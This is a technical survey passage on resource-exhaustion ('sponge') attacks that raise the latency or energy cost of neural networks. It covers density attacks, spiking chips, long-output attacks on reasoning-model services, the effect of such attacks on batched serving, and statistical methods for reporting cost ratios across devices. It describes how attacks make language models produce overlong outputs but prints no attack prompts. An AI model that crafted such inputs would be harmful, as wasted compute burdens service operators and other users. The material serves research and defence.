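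With a kernel that skips zeros, an attack on density could cause a real delay. If the kernel makes benign inputs 1.6 times as fast and an attacker removes all the zeros, latency could rise by a factor of about 1.6, or slightly more if the kernel still spends time checking for zeros. An attacker who can only change the input would probably fall well short of this upper limit, as the sponge images did in the simulator.

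Handling several inputs together reduces both the benefit and the possible damage. The kernel can skip a column only if the activation is zero for every input. If the zeros fall independently, the share of columns it has to read is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ,

where d is the activation density and n the number of inputs. At a density of 0.5, the kernel reads half the columns for one input but 94% for four. An attack can then add very little.

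CPUs can use similar software, such as a convolution algorithm by Kurtz and colleagues, cited by Müller and Quiring, that uses activation sparsity to speed up image networks. Whether a CPU or GPU is exposed to density attacks therefore depends on the software it runs. With standard dense kernels, the number of multiplications stays the same, and any extra energy use comes from the values being multiplied. With sparse kernels, denser activations can also increase running time, at most cancelling the speed-up that the zeros provided.

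### Spiking chips

Spiking networks are a more direct target. Their neurons send brief signals called spikes instead of passing on numbers at every step. A neuron adds up incoming spikes and sends one when the total reaches a threshold. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi do most of their work only when a spike arrives, so an input that causes more spikes uses more energy.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, tested two attacks on three such networks. One network recognises handwritten digits and another recognises gestures, both filmed by an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. The third recognises spoken digits. One attack computes a separate change for each recording, and the other flips the same fixed set of positions in every recording.

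| Attack and task | Ratio of spikes | Ratio of synaptic operations | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, handwritten digits | 1.87 | 1.50 | 99.5% |
| Separate, spoken digits | 1.80 | 1.61 | 99.9% |
| Separate, gestures | 2.46 | 2.60 | 98.5% |
| Fixed, handwritten digits | 1.39 | 1.19 | 91% |
| Fixed, spoken digits | 1.33 | 1.24 | 73% |
| Fixed, gestures | 1.05 | 1.09 | 89% |

A synaptic operation is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron. A spike from a neuron with more connections causes more operations, which is why the first two columns differ.

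Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy rather than measuring it on a chip. They multiplied the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for the first Loihi chip, so their energy ratios are the same as the operation ratios in the table. Gu and colleagues note that this estimate omits static power and the energy for updating the neurons' totals. If these made up half of the benign energy and stayed constant, the largest ratio would fall from 2.60 to 1.80.

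By this estimate, the fixed attack on the gesture network adds about 0.8 millijoules per recording. At one recording per second, that is 70 joules a day, or about 0.13% of the energy in a 15 watt-hour phone battery. The separate attack adds about 13 millijoules, but Gu and colleagues report that preparing each gesture recording takes about four minutes on an A100, so this attack is impractical against a sensor that runs continuously.

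These attacks are meant to waste energy without causing a noticeable delay. Each network processes its recording in a fixed number of time steps. With the separate attack, the leading answer became final 32 steps earlier out of 300 for handwritten digits and 6 steps later out of 1,450 for gestures. A monitor that measures only latency might therefore miss the attack, even though the chip performs up to 2.6 times as many synaptic operations.

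## Does a higher cost per request slow down a shared service?

An attack can make one request take ten times as much computation and still hardly delay other users. Nearly all the measurements so far were taken with one input running alone on one device, but commercial language model services process many users' requests on the same GPU. Whether the extra computation delays those users depends mainly on how the server batches requests and how close it is to capacity.

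### Static and continuous batching

Each decoding step is memory-bound, so a server can generate a token for every request in a batch in little more time than it needs for a single request. With static batching, the server processes a group of requests and accepts no new ones until it has finished the longest answer, as *APEX* (2024) explains. With continuous batching, it updates the batch after every step, so a waiting request can replace one that has finished. Orca, a serving system from 2022, introduced this method, and *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes it as standard in modern systems.

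Suppose a server has 16 slots, a long queue and a step time of 30 milliseconds. Answers of 100 tokens take 3 seconds each, so the server finishes 5.3 requests per second. Now suppose one slot is always generating a 2,000-token answer, which takes 60 seconds. With static batching, the other 15 requests in each batch wait for the long one, and the server finishes 0.25 of these shorter requests per second. With continuous batching, the other 15 slots keep taking new requests and finish 5 per second, 6% fewer than before.

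Two measures show what users experience. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token of the answer, and includes any wait for a slot as well as prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between the remaining tokens. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) defines it as

time per output token = (arrival of last token − arrival of first token) / (n − 1),

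where n is the number of output tokens. The total latency is therefore

latency = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token.

An attacker who lengthens an answer raises n only for that request. Other users' answers stay the same length, so the attack can delay them only through the other two quantities.

### Long outputs under continuous batching

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how an existing attack affected other users' requests on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre GPU. They ran Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in vLLM, a widely used serving program with continuous batching. The batch size was 16, and the attack made 50 to 75% of the requests run long. Other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per output token rose by 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%. Wang and colleagues conclude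 that attacks of this kind mostly slow down the attacker's own requests.

Memory bandwidth explains the 5 milliseconds. At each step, the GPU has to read the weights and the stored values for all earlier tokens of every request. Longer answers add more stored values to read, which lengthens the step, and no request gets its next token until the step is complete. Profiling supports this explanation, because the kernel that reads the stored values took longer as they accumulated, while kernels limited by arithmetic did not.

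The size of the increase is plausible too. With 16-bit numbers, Qwen3-8B stores about 147 kilobytes per token. The L40S has a rated bandwidth of 864 gigabytes per second, so it can read 4.3 gigabytes in 5 milliseconds. That is the stored data for about 29,000 tokens, or 1,800 for each of the 16 requests. An H100 has about four times the bandwidth, so reading the same data would add little more than a millisecond.

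The percentage depends on the baseline. If an increase of 5 milliseconds is 7%, the benign time per output token was about 71 milliseconds. In the team's main experiments, which used the same model and type of GPU, the benign time was 35 milliseconds, so the same increase would be 14%. Few users would notice either increase. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives 50 to 100 milliseconds per token as the usual target for interactive services.

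Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the delay. A long-running request raises other users' average time to first token by at most its prefill time divided by the batch size B, however long its answer becomes. The limit holds only if the GPU has memory to spare and the load stays below 1 − 1/B of capacity (94% for a batch size of 16). They also found that service degrades badly when requests exhaust the GPU's memory.

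Longer answers bring a server closer to that load limit. The average number of slots in use equals the number of requests arriving per second multiplied by the average number of seconds each one stays. In the example with 16 slots, two 3-second requests per second occupy 6 slots on average. If one request in twenty takes 60 seconds instead, the average rises to 11.7 slots, and nobody waits long. If one in ten takes that long, the requests would need 17.4 slots, so a queue forms and keeps growing. The small increases on the L40S therefore don't show how a service already near capacity would respond.

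### When requests have to queue

Long requests do much more harm on a server that handles one request at a time. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, apply a standard formula for the average wait when requests arrive at random:

average wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ)).

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared processing time, and ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. Because processing time is squared, a few very long requests can account for most of the average wait. If a request arrives every 10 seconds on average and each takes 2 seconds to process, the average wait is 0.25 seconds. If one request in a hundred instead takes 100 seconds, the average processing time rises by 49%, but the average wait rises 30-fold to 7.4 seconds. Stopping every request after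 20 seconds would reduce the wait to 0.5 seconds.

*ReasoningBomb* includes a simulation with such a queue. Each request occupied all eight A100 GPUs of a server, so the next request had to wait. The benign requests were short factual questions, and the table shows the effect of replacing 10% of them with attack prompts.

| Output limit (tokens) | Benign requests per minute, no attack | Under attack | Change | Computing time taken by attack prompts |
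|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | −28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | −34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | −44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | −49.8% | 64.3% |

If benign requests had taken as long as in the baseline, their throughput would have fallen by about the percentage in the last column. It fell by roughly that much only with the lowest limit. With the higher limits, the remaining benign requests must have been faster than the baseline ones, perhaps because the simulation used only 100 questions. The halving of throughput also depends on the assumption that the server handles one request at a time. With continuous batching, each long answer would occupy only one slot in the batch.

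### Energy in a shared batch

Batching also changes how much energy an attack uses. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a whole server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs running a model with 27 billion parameters. The first row of the table comes from mathematics problems that the server handled one at a time, and the other rows come from chat requests under continuous batching.

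| Load | Tokens per second | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 48 | 29.8 J |
| 1 new request per second | 401 | 3.0 J |
| 16 new requests per second | 1,494 | 0.9 J |

Between the last two rows, the server produced 1,093 more tokens per second and drew 190 more watts, so each additional token needed about 0.17 joules. An attack that adds 1,000 tokens would use about 30 kilojoules on an otherwise idle server, but perhaps 0.2 kilojoules on one that is already handling other requests and has spare capacity. The smaller figure is a rough estimate because the additional tokens in the table came from more requests, not longer ones, and longer requests need more memory traffic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from 1 to 64 simultaneous requests on an H100 cut the GPU's energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47.

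The energy ratio can also be far below the token ratio. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* reports a test in which an H200 processed 16 requests together, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. Lengthening the answers from 10 to 512 tokens, a factor of 51, multiplied energy by only 5.0 (from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules), probably because prefill used most of the energy when answers were short.

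A meter also can't directly measure the energy use of a single request in a batch. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all 255 non-empty subsets of eight requests and averaged the energy each request added over all the orders in which the requests could have joined the batch. Dividing the batch's energy in proportion to tokens instead assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. Requests with long prompts got too large a share, because an input token needs much less energy than an output token.

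### The Azure translator test

In the best-known result on a commercial service, Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. They sent one 50-character text at a time, without knowing the model, the hardware or whether Azure batched requests. They suspected that Azure cached translations, because inputs that had been slow stopped being slow. The test shows a long delay for the sender, but it gives no cost ratio for any particular device, and the team didn't measure whether other customers waited longer.

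The baseline of 1 millisecond is doubtful. On the team's own GPU, translating a natural sentence took 53 to 310 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Service limits* lists a typical response time of 150 to 300 milliseconds for texts of up to 100 characters, and a maximum of 15 seconds. A reply to Martin's (2020) question on Microsoft's forum, *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services*, gave the same typical range and a maximum of 13 seconds. With a baseline of 150 to 300 milliseconds, 6 seconds is 20 to 40 times as long, not 6,000 times. The team measured similar ratios, 23 to 43, for most of the translation models it attacked directly on its own GPU. The 1 millisecond may have been the time to retrieve a cached translation, or Azure's reported time may have left out part of the processing.

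Shumailov and colleagues inferred that energy had also risen by a factor in the thousands, but their own measurements make this unlikely. A GTX 1080 Ti running at its limit of 250 watts for the full 6 seconds would use 1,500 joules. The lowest-energy natural translation they measured on that GPU used 6.1 joules, so the ratio would be about 240. Azure probably used different hardware, but the output length also suggests a smaller factor. The 50-character inputs produced translations of thousands of characters, perhaps 100 times the normal length. If the server was handling other requests during those 6 seconds, the attack added even less energy. The ratio could be in the thousands if the benign translation came from a cache, but it would then compare running the model with looking up a stored answer.

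### From a slower model to a failed service

A slower model causes a failure only if the system around it can't absorb the delay. For a system whose stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues use the same kind of formula as the one for the scaling share. If an attack multiplies the time of one stage by A, and that stage takes a fraction f of the benign latency T, the system misses a deadline D only if

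A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

Suppose a camera system takes 40 milliseconds to process an image and must finish within 100. If the attacked stage normally takes a quarter of the 40 milliseconds, an attack must slow that stage by a factor of more than 7 to cause a missed deadline. If the stage normally takes 90% of the time, a factor of 2.7 is enough. SlowTrack, an attack on the software that follows objects from one video frame to the next, slowed that stage by an average factor of 454 but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.

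A service's existing limits can turn a delay into lost data or missing output. When Li, Ji and colleagues added batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds to one of the pipelines they attacked, it either slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or had to discard 96.7% of its data. A translation system that times out after 15 seconds keeps the delay short, but the user gets no translation.

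Queues can also turn a small increase in workload into a much larger delay. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small device answers easy inputs and sends hard ones to a shared cloud server. It multiplied the cloud's workload by only 2.16, without any additional inputs, but the 99th-percentile latency of benign requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how requests were spaced in time. The delay also depends on how busy the server was before the attack. According to the formula for the average wait, if processing times stay the same, multiplying the workload by 2.16 makes the average wait 2.5 times as long on a server that was busy 10% of the time, but 9.5 times as long on one that was busy 40% of the time. GateDrain delayed other users far more than the much longer outputs did on the L40S, even though it increased the workload only modestly.

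The harm also depends on what the system does with a late result. In simulated driving, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues point out that with a similar delay, a vehicle programmed to stop safely when its perception falls behind would stop instead of crashing.

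## How should cost ratios be computed and reported across devices?

The same measurements can give a cost ratio of 5.55 or 1.19, depending on how a researcher averages them. Suppose an attack raises one image's processing time from 1 to 10 milliseconds and another's from 100 to 110. The ratios are 10 and 1.1, and researchers can combine them in at least three ways.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
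|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | (10 + 1.1) / 2 | 5.55 | The average slowdown factor, if every image counts equally |
| Geometric mean | √(10 × 1.1) | 3.32 | The typical factor, if a doubling and a halving cancel out |
| Ratio of totals | (10 + 110) / (1 + 100) | 1.19 | How much longer the device needs for the whole set |

The mean ratio depends heavily on the smallest benign time. If the faster image had a benign time of 0.5 milliseconds instead of 1, the mean ratio would nearly double to 10.55, while the ratio of totals would still be 1.19. The ratio of totals is the relevant one for battery life, electricity use or server capacity, but the other two may matter more to individual users.

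### Averages over inputs and over devices

Computer scientists argued about these averages in the 1980s. To compare machines, they commonly ran a set of test programs, divided each machine's times by those of a reference machine, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that an arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommended the geometric mean, which gives the same comparison between two machines whichever machine is the reference.

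Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it isn't proportional to the time a computer needs. He used one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples, in which the first program makes up 60% of the workload and the second 40%. Processor X takes 20 units of time for the first and 40 for the second, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is 36% slower on this workload. The weighted geometric mean is 26.4 for X and 23.0 for Y, which makes Y look faster.

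Smith's rule is to add up the times before dividing. In *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, Hoefler and Belli (2015) similarly advise averaging the underlying costs where they are available and using the geometric mean of ratios only where they aren't. For an attack on a single device, this means totalling the benign and attacked costs separately, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs. The weights can matter as much as the method. If 99% of the images in the example above were of the fast kind, the ratio of totals would be 5.5 instead of 1.19.

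When two attacks are compared on several devices, it is usually better to report each device separately than to combine the results. Suppose attack A causes twice the delay of attack B on one device and half the delay on another. The ratios of A to B are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so A seems 25% worse. But the ratios of B to A are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so B seems 25% worse too. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, but it doesn't show that each device has a different worst attack. Adding up the delays gives a total that depends mostly on the slowest device. Totals make sense only for someone who owns a known mix of devices and can weight each type by its share of the work.

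Gu and colleagues add that researchers who match attacked inputs with benign ones must not match them on anything the attack changes. For example, comparing an attacked translation with benign translations of the same output length removes most of the attack's effect from the ratio. When the benign cost is zero, as with the number of objects detected in an empty street, the ratio is undefined. Some researchers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid this, but the result then depends on the constant. Gu and colleagues advise reporting the absolute change instead.

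### The largest ratio

Papers often report both the average increase and the largest increase for any input. The largest of many noisy ratios is too high even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose an attack has no effect, and single timings vary with a standard deviation of 5%. The ratio of two such timings has a standard deviation of about 7%, and the largest of 1,000 ratios will typically be about 1.23. If the researcher averages ten runs of each image before dividing, the largest ratio will still be about 1.07. These figures assume that timing errors follow a bell curve, but an occasional interruption can double the length of a run, so the largest ratio can be much higher.

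Repeating every measurement reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because choosing the largest ratio still favours images whose errors increased it. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the image from one set of runs, timing it again, and reporting only the new runs. Chen and colleagues ran every altered image at least ten times when testing DeepPerform, yet one of their maximum increases was an implausible 1,496%. A second set of runs on that image would probably have shown whether the increase was real.

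### Energy with and without idle power

A device draws power even when idle, so a researcher can report either gross energy, which is all the energy the device used during the task, or net energy, which subtracts what it would have used if idle over the same time. Suppose a device draws 50 watts when idle, 100 watts for 1 second on a benign input, and 150 watts for 2 seconds under attack. The attack raises gross energy from 100 to 300 joules, a ratio of 3, and net energy from 50 to 200 joules, a ratio of 4.

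| Measure | Benign | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross energy | 100 J | 300 J | 3 |
| Net energy | 50 J | 200 J | 4 |
| Total over 10 seconds, with one input | 550 J | 700 J | 1.27 |

Gross energy suits a device that processes inputs one after another or switches off when it finishes. Net energy is the extra energy the computation uses on a machine that would be on anyway. The last row describes a camera that stays on and processes one image every ten seconds. Idle power accounts for most of its total energy use in both cases.

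A simple formula connects the first two measures:

gross ratio = w × net ratio + (1 − w) × latency ratio,

where w is the share of benign gross energy that remains after subtracting idle power. In the example, w is 0.5, the net ratio is 4 and the latency ratio is 2, which gives 3. Subtracting idle power therefore raises the energy ratio only if the attack increases average power. If average power falls, as it did when NMTSloth lengthened translations on a GPU, subtraction lowers the ratio.

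Subtracting idle power also magnifies measurement errors. If a board draws 60 watts on a benign input and 50 when idle, an error of up to 5 watts in the idle figure means the benign net power could be anywhere from 5 to 15 watts, and the ratio can change threefold. Camargo reports gross energy and records each platform's idle power separately, so readers can calculate net energy themselves. This is a sensible default for attack studies too.

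### What a claim about several devices requires

A claim that an attack "holds on more than one device" should mean that the same attack raises latency or energy use on each one. To test this, the researcher has to run the same inputs on the same trained model in the same number format on every device. If the attacker optimises the inputs separately for each device, the experiment supports only the claim that every tested device has some input that slows it down. It doesn't show that a single malicious image would slow down both a phone and a server.

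Sometimes the same number format can't be used on every device, because an accelerator accepts only 8-bit numbers. The result then comes from a different version of the model as well as a different device, which may or may not matter. Gu and colleagues describe EVADE, a re-test of four attacks on object detectors. All four still worked after the models were converted to other file formats, and one, Overload, also worked on 8-bit models. None worked on a version or size of the detector other than the one it was made for.

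Even with identical weights and inputs, two devices may do different amounts of work because they round differently. Processors add up long sums in different orders, and the order can slightly change the rounded result. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. If an early-exit network stops at a confidence of 0.9, one chip might calculate 0.9001 and stop while another calculates 0.8999 and continues. A language model might output a different word when two are almost equally probable, and all the text after it may then differ.

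Researchers can check for this by logging the exits, blocks or tokens on each device and reporting how often they match. If output lengths differ, the latency ratio on each device splits into two parts:

latency ratio = token ratio × ratio of average time per token.

Most of the difference in cost ratio between two devices may come from the token ratio rather than from how fast each device processes the attack. To compare the hardware alone, a researcher can record the tokens from one device and force the other to process the same sequence.

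The claim also needs an interval for the ratio on each device. For n matched pairs of inputs, one can calculate

d = ln(cost under attack / benign cost)

for each pair, and then

interval = exp(mean of d ± 1.645 × SD / √n),

where SD is the standard deviation of the d values. This gives a 90% interval for the geometric mean. For a ratio of totals, one can use the bootstrap: draw n pairs at random from the data, allowing repeats, calculate the ratio of totals, and do this several thousand times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. With either method, there is only about a 5% chance that the lower end lies above the true ratio.

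The pairs have to be pairs of inputs. If a researcher times 20 images 100 times each, the result is 20 independent samples of the attack's effect, not 2,000, as Gu and colleagues point out. Counting all 2,000 timings as independent could make the interval ten times too narrow. Camargo uses repeated trials as the samples, which is reasonable because that study compares two ways of doing the same calculation on a fixed set of recordings. An attack's effect, however, can vary greatly between images.

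The lower end of the interval should exceed a threshold chosen before the measurements. A threshold of 1 tests only whether there is any slowdown. A higher threshold, perhaps based on the delay at which a system would miss its deadline, tests whether the slowdown matters. Camargo's energy results illustrate this, although they concern audio processing. The table gives the factor by which the newer method reduced energy.

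| Device | Energy ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.63 | 2.42 to 2.81 |
| V100 | 1.44 | 1.42 to 1.47 |
| Apple M4 Pro | 2.68 | 2.65 to 2.76 |
| Apple A18 Pro | 3.03 | 2.92 to 3.08 |

The claim holds on all four devices with a threshold of 1.4, but fails with a threshold of 1.5 because of the V100, however large the other ratios are. The average of the four ratios is 2.4, which would mislead a V100 owner about what to expect.

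### Testing several devices at once

Each such test has up to a 5% chance of passing when it should fail. Running many tests usually calls for a correction, but whether one is needed here depends on the claim.

A claim that the cost ratio exceeds a threshold on every tested device needs no correction for multiple testing if it is made only when each device passes its own test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, the ratio on at least one device is no higher than the threshold, and that device passes its test at most 5% of the time. The chance of wrongly making the claim is therefore at most 5%, however many devices are tested.

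A claim that an attack works on at least one device needs a correction for multiple tests, because each additional device is another chance of a false alarm. If an attack has no effect on any of ten devices, and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten devices has to pass at 0.5%. The same concern applies when a researcher tests ten devices and then lists the three that passed. Camargo corrects for multiple tests when checking whether a speech recogniser keeps its accuracy at several model sizes, since otherwise one could pick the size with the best-looking result.

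The stricter claim is harder to prove. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that five independent experiments all detect it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To raise that to 80%, each experiment needs a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and therefore about 1.8 times as many runs.

To show that an attack has no important effect on a device, the upper end of the interval has to lie below the threshold for an important effect. A failed test isn't enough, since the experiment may have been too noisy. To show that an attack slows one device by a larger factor than another, the two ratios have to be compared directly. For example, if the ratio is 1.10 on a CPU, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.19, and 1.07 on a GPU, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.17, only the CPU's interval lies entirely above 1, but that doesn't mean the two ratios differ. Dividing the CPU's ratio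 by the GPU's gives 1.03, with an interval from about 0.91 to 1.16, so the attack could slow the CPU by a larger or smaller factor than the GPU.

### Choosing the devices

Passing on all tested devices means little if the devices are nearly the same. Two GPUs of the same generation have similar cores, memory and software, so testing on the second mostly repeats the test on the first. Research on designing efficient networks gives some idea of how much testing on different devices adds. Lu, Yang and colleagues compared how devices rank 10,000 image classifiers from fastest to slowest in *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021). They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two devices produce the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

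| Devices | Rank correlation of latencies |
|---|---|
| Any two of four tablets | above 0.98 |
| Two desktop CPUs, two GPUs or two FPGAs | mostly about 0.9 or higher |
| A Samsung tablet and an Intel desktop CPU | 0.78 |
| The same tablet and an Nvidia T4 GPU | 0.72 |

Agreement within a device type may be somewhat weaker than it appears. The FPGA latencies came from a performance model of nine configurations of one board, and the CPU latencies came from tables of layer times, which probably miss some irregularities of real hardware. Device types disagreed enough that networks the researchers selected for speed on the desktop CPU or the T4 were far from the best choices for the tablet.

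Lu and colleagues explain the agreement partly with the roofline model. If two networks are both memory-bound on two devices, or both compute-bound, they should rank in the same order on both devices. The sampled networks perform 2.6 to 5.4 FLOPs per byte moved, and the tablets' ridge points are about 3 or lower, so arithmetic limits most of the networks on all the tablets. A T4's ridge point is about 25, based on its rated speed for 32-bit numbers, so memory traffic would limit the same networks there.

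Rankings from one device can show which of two attacks is worse on a similar device, but like the correlations between FLOPs and latency, they don't determine cost ratios. Rank correlation is still useful for choosing devices because it takes few measurements. Lu and colleagues found that timing 30 to 50 networks was enough to estimate it reliably. A researcher could time a similar number of inputs on several candidate devices, then prefer those whose rankings correlate least with the rankings from devices already tested.

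The choice of devices should also reflect how the attack adds work. If an attack makes activations denser, a CPU and a GPU with standard software should both show almost no slowdown, and only a chip or program that skips zeros would reveal one. Testing on a CPU, a GPU and an accelerator that skips zeros is therefore much more informative than testing on three GPUs. If an attack makes an adaptive network run more blocks, it is useful to compare a processor with high launch overhead to one with little. If an attack floods a detector with imaginary objects, it matters which processor runs non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections. According to Gu and colleagues, EVADE found that this step could take up to 2 seconds on a CPU with the YOLOv5 detector, but could not exceed budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a GPU.

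Software settings can matter as much as the processor. The same step took less than 500 milliseconds with the newer YOLOv8, even on a CPU, because that model passes on at most 8,000 candidate objects instead of 25,000. *Overload* (2023), which introduced one of the attacks that EVADE tested, reports that the attack multiplied YOLOv5's latency on an Nvidia Jetson NX by about 13, from a typical 16.4 milliseconds. That is more than 200 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with EVADE's conclusion for GPUs unless the settings or software differed. Gu and colleagues note that the original evaluations didn't state several decisive settings, such as image resolution and the confidence threshold.

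*Overload* also tested several other GPUs and concluded that the attack works across them but that its strength depends on the hardware. Such a test can show little more than the direction of the effect on those GPUs, and it doesn't support any claim about a phone's CPU.

### Why FLOPs still belong in the report

Operation counts are still useful. A FLOPs ratio has no timing noise, and anyone with the model, the input and the counting convention can reproduce it exactly if the network follows the same execution path. It also stays comparable when hardware changes. A latency ratio measured on a GTX 1080 Ti is of little use for predicting the ratio on a GPU released ten years later, but a researcher who knows the FLOPs ratio can run benign inputs on the new GPU to estimate the scaling share, then predict the slowdown.

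Operation counts are also practical for developing attacks, because a search can't repeatedly time thousands of candidate images. Chen and colleagues used FLOPs to guide their search, which is sound even where FLOPs predict the final delay poorly, as long as someone measures that delay afterwards.

A FLOP count can expose errors in measurements. Chen and colleagues tested DeepShallow on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ phone with enough battery charge to classify 10,000 ordinary images of house numbers. The same charge was enough for only 4,145 randomly changed images, so each one used about 2.4 times as much energy. But running the whole network on every changed image would raise the total FLOPs by a factor of only about 1.6. Extra layers therefore can't easily explain the result, and some other cause, such as the phone's temperature, probably contributed.

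The count has to measure the work that takes the time and energy. For attacks that make activations denser, that is the number of effective operations rather than FLOPs. EVADE uses a count rather than latency because counts are reproducible on different hardware, but it counts the objects that remain after non-maximum suppression. Software caps this number, by default at 300. Gu and colleagues object that the cap applies only after suppression, the slow step, has finished, so it doesn't make that step faster. Lowering the cap to 10 reduced the count under attack to between 6 and 8, which makes the defence look successful even though suppression takes as long as before. The number of candidates entering suppression would have been the better measure.

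A paper should report operation counts as well as measured latency or energy, because they measure different things. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting any latency figure with at least one count that doesn't depend on the implementation, along with the exact processor, batch size and software. Papers should also list library and driver versions. Without them, Barba Roque and Cruz found it hard to tell why an older formula failed on a new GPU.

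### Current practice

Gu and colleagues reviewed the field and found three recurring weaknesses. Papers make different assumptions about what the attacker can do, or don't state them. They also use latency, frame rate, FLOPs, energy and crash rate interchangeably as measures of success, so their results can't be compared. And no benchmark covers both vision systems and language-model services under attack, although a self-driving car may contain both. Perception studies often time their attacks on a single RTX 2080 Ti or a Jetson board.

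Gu and colleagues therefore ask for five things in every evaluation:

- the attacker's access, knowledge and budget;
- a measured cost together with a count of the work;
- the baseline, including whether it is an average benign input or the most expensive one;
- the effect on the whole system, such as missed deadlines;
- the result against any caps or monitors that a real system would have.

Two papers show why the baseline matters. DeepSloth's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 is the added latency divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, not the ratio of attacked to benign latency. The ratios to benign latency were about 1.5 and 22. The text of Groundswell, an attack on object detectors, reports a more than 300-fold increase in candidate objects and a 250% increase in run time. Its table implies that candidates increased about 188-fold (from 101 to about 19,000)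 and run time increased by 172% (from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds). Readers could correct the figures in both papers only because the papers also gave the underlying values.

The wording of a ratio can also make it ambiguous. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which proposes a defence for object detectors, ran the Overload attack on versions of two detectors built with ONNX and TensorRT, two formats for running trained networks efficiently. It reports that execution time "increases by 1.1–13.5×". The lower figure could mean a ratio of 1.1, which noise alone could produce, or an increase of 110%, which is a ratio of 2.1. Giving both measurements with the ratio, for example "from 20 to 22 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.1", would avoid the ambiguity.

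### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers for an attack on an early-exit image classifier. It assumes 200 pairs of benign and attacked images, processed one at a time in random order, with 16-bit weights and the same exit threshold on every device. The attack multiplies total FLOPs by 1.60. Each ratio divides the attacked total by the benign total, with 90% intervals in brackets. Energy is gross.

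| | Server CPU | Desktop GPU | Phone accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the same exit as on the CPU | – | 99.5% | 97% |
| Average latency, benign | 40 ms | 6.0 ms | 15.0 ms |
| Average latency, attacked | 62 ms | 6.9 ms | 15.3 ms |
| Latency ratio | 1.55 (1.52–1.58) | 1.15 (1.11–1.19) | 1.02 (0.97–1.07) |
| Average energy, benign | 4.0 J | 0.90 J | 45 mJ |
| Average energy, attacked | 6.2 J | 1.17 J | 47 mJ |
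| Energy ratio | 1.55 (1.50–1.60) | 1.30 (1.22–1.38) | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Energy instrument | RAPL, CPU package | NVML, whole board | Battery current, whole phone |
| Idle power | 35 W | 25 W | 0.8 W |

Suppose the researchers chose a latency threshold of 1.10 in advance. The CPU and the GPU pass, but the phone doesn't, so the researchers can't claim a slowdown of at least 10% on all three devices. They can make that claim for the CPU and the GPU if both still pass after a correction for testing three devices. The phone's upper limit of 1.07 is below the threshold, so they can say that the attack slows the phone by less than 10%, but not whether it slows the phone at all.

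Other patterns of results permit other wording:

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| FLOPs rose, and nobody measured latency or energy | "Increases computation by 60%" |
| The lower limit exceeds the threshold on the only device tested | "Slows this model by at least 10% on an RTX 4090" |
| The lower limit exceeds the threshold on every device | "Slows this model by at least 10% on all three devices tested" |
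| Some devices pass after correction, and others don't | "Slows this model by at least 10% on the CPU and the desktop GPU", with the other results stated |
| The interval includes both 1 and the threshold | "The result on this device is inconclusive" |
| The upper limit is below the threshold | "Slows this model by less than 10% on this device" |
| The interval for one device's ratio divided by another's lies above 1 | "Slows the CPU by a larger factor than the GPU" |
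| Latency rose, and nobody measured energy | The latency claim alone |
| The energy figures come from a simulator | "A simulated zero-skipping chip would use an estimated 30% more energy" |
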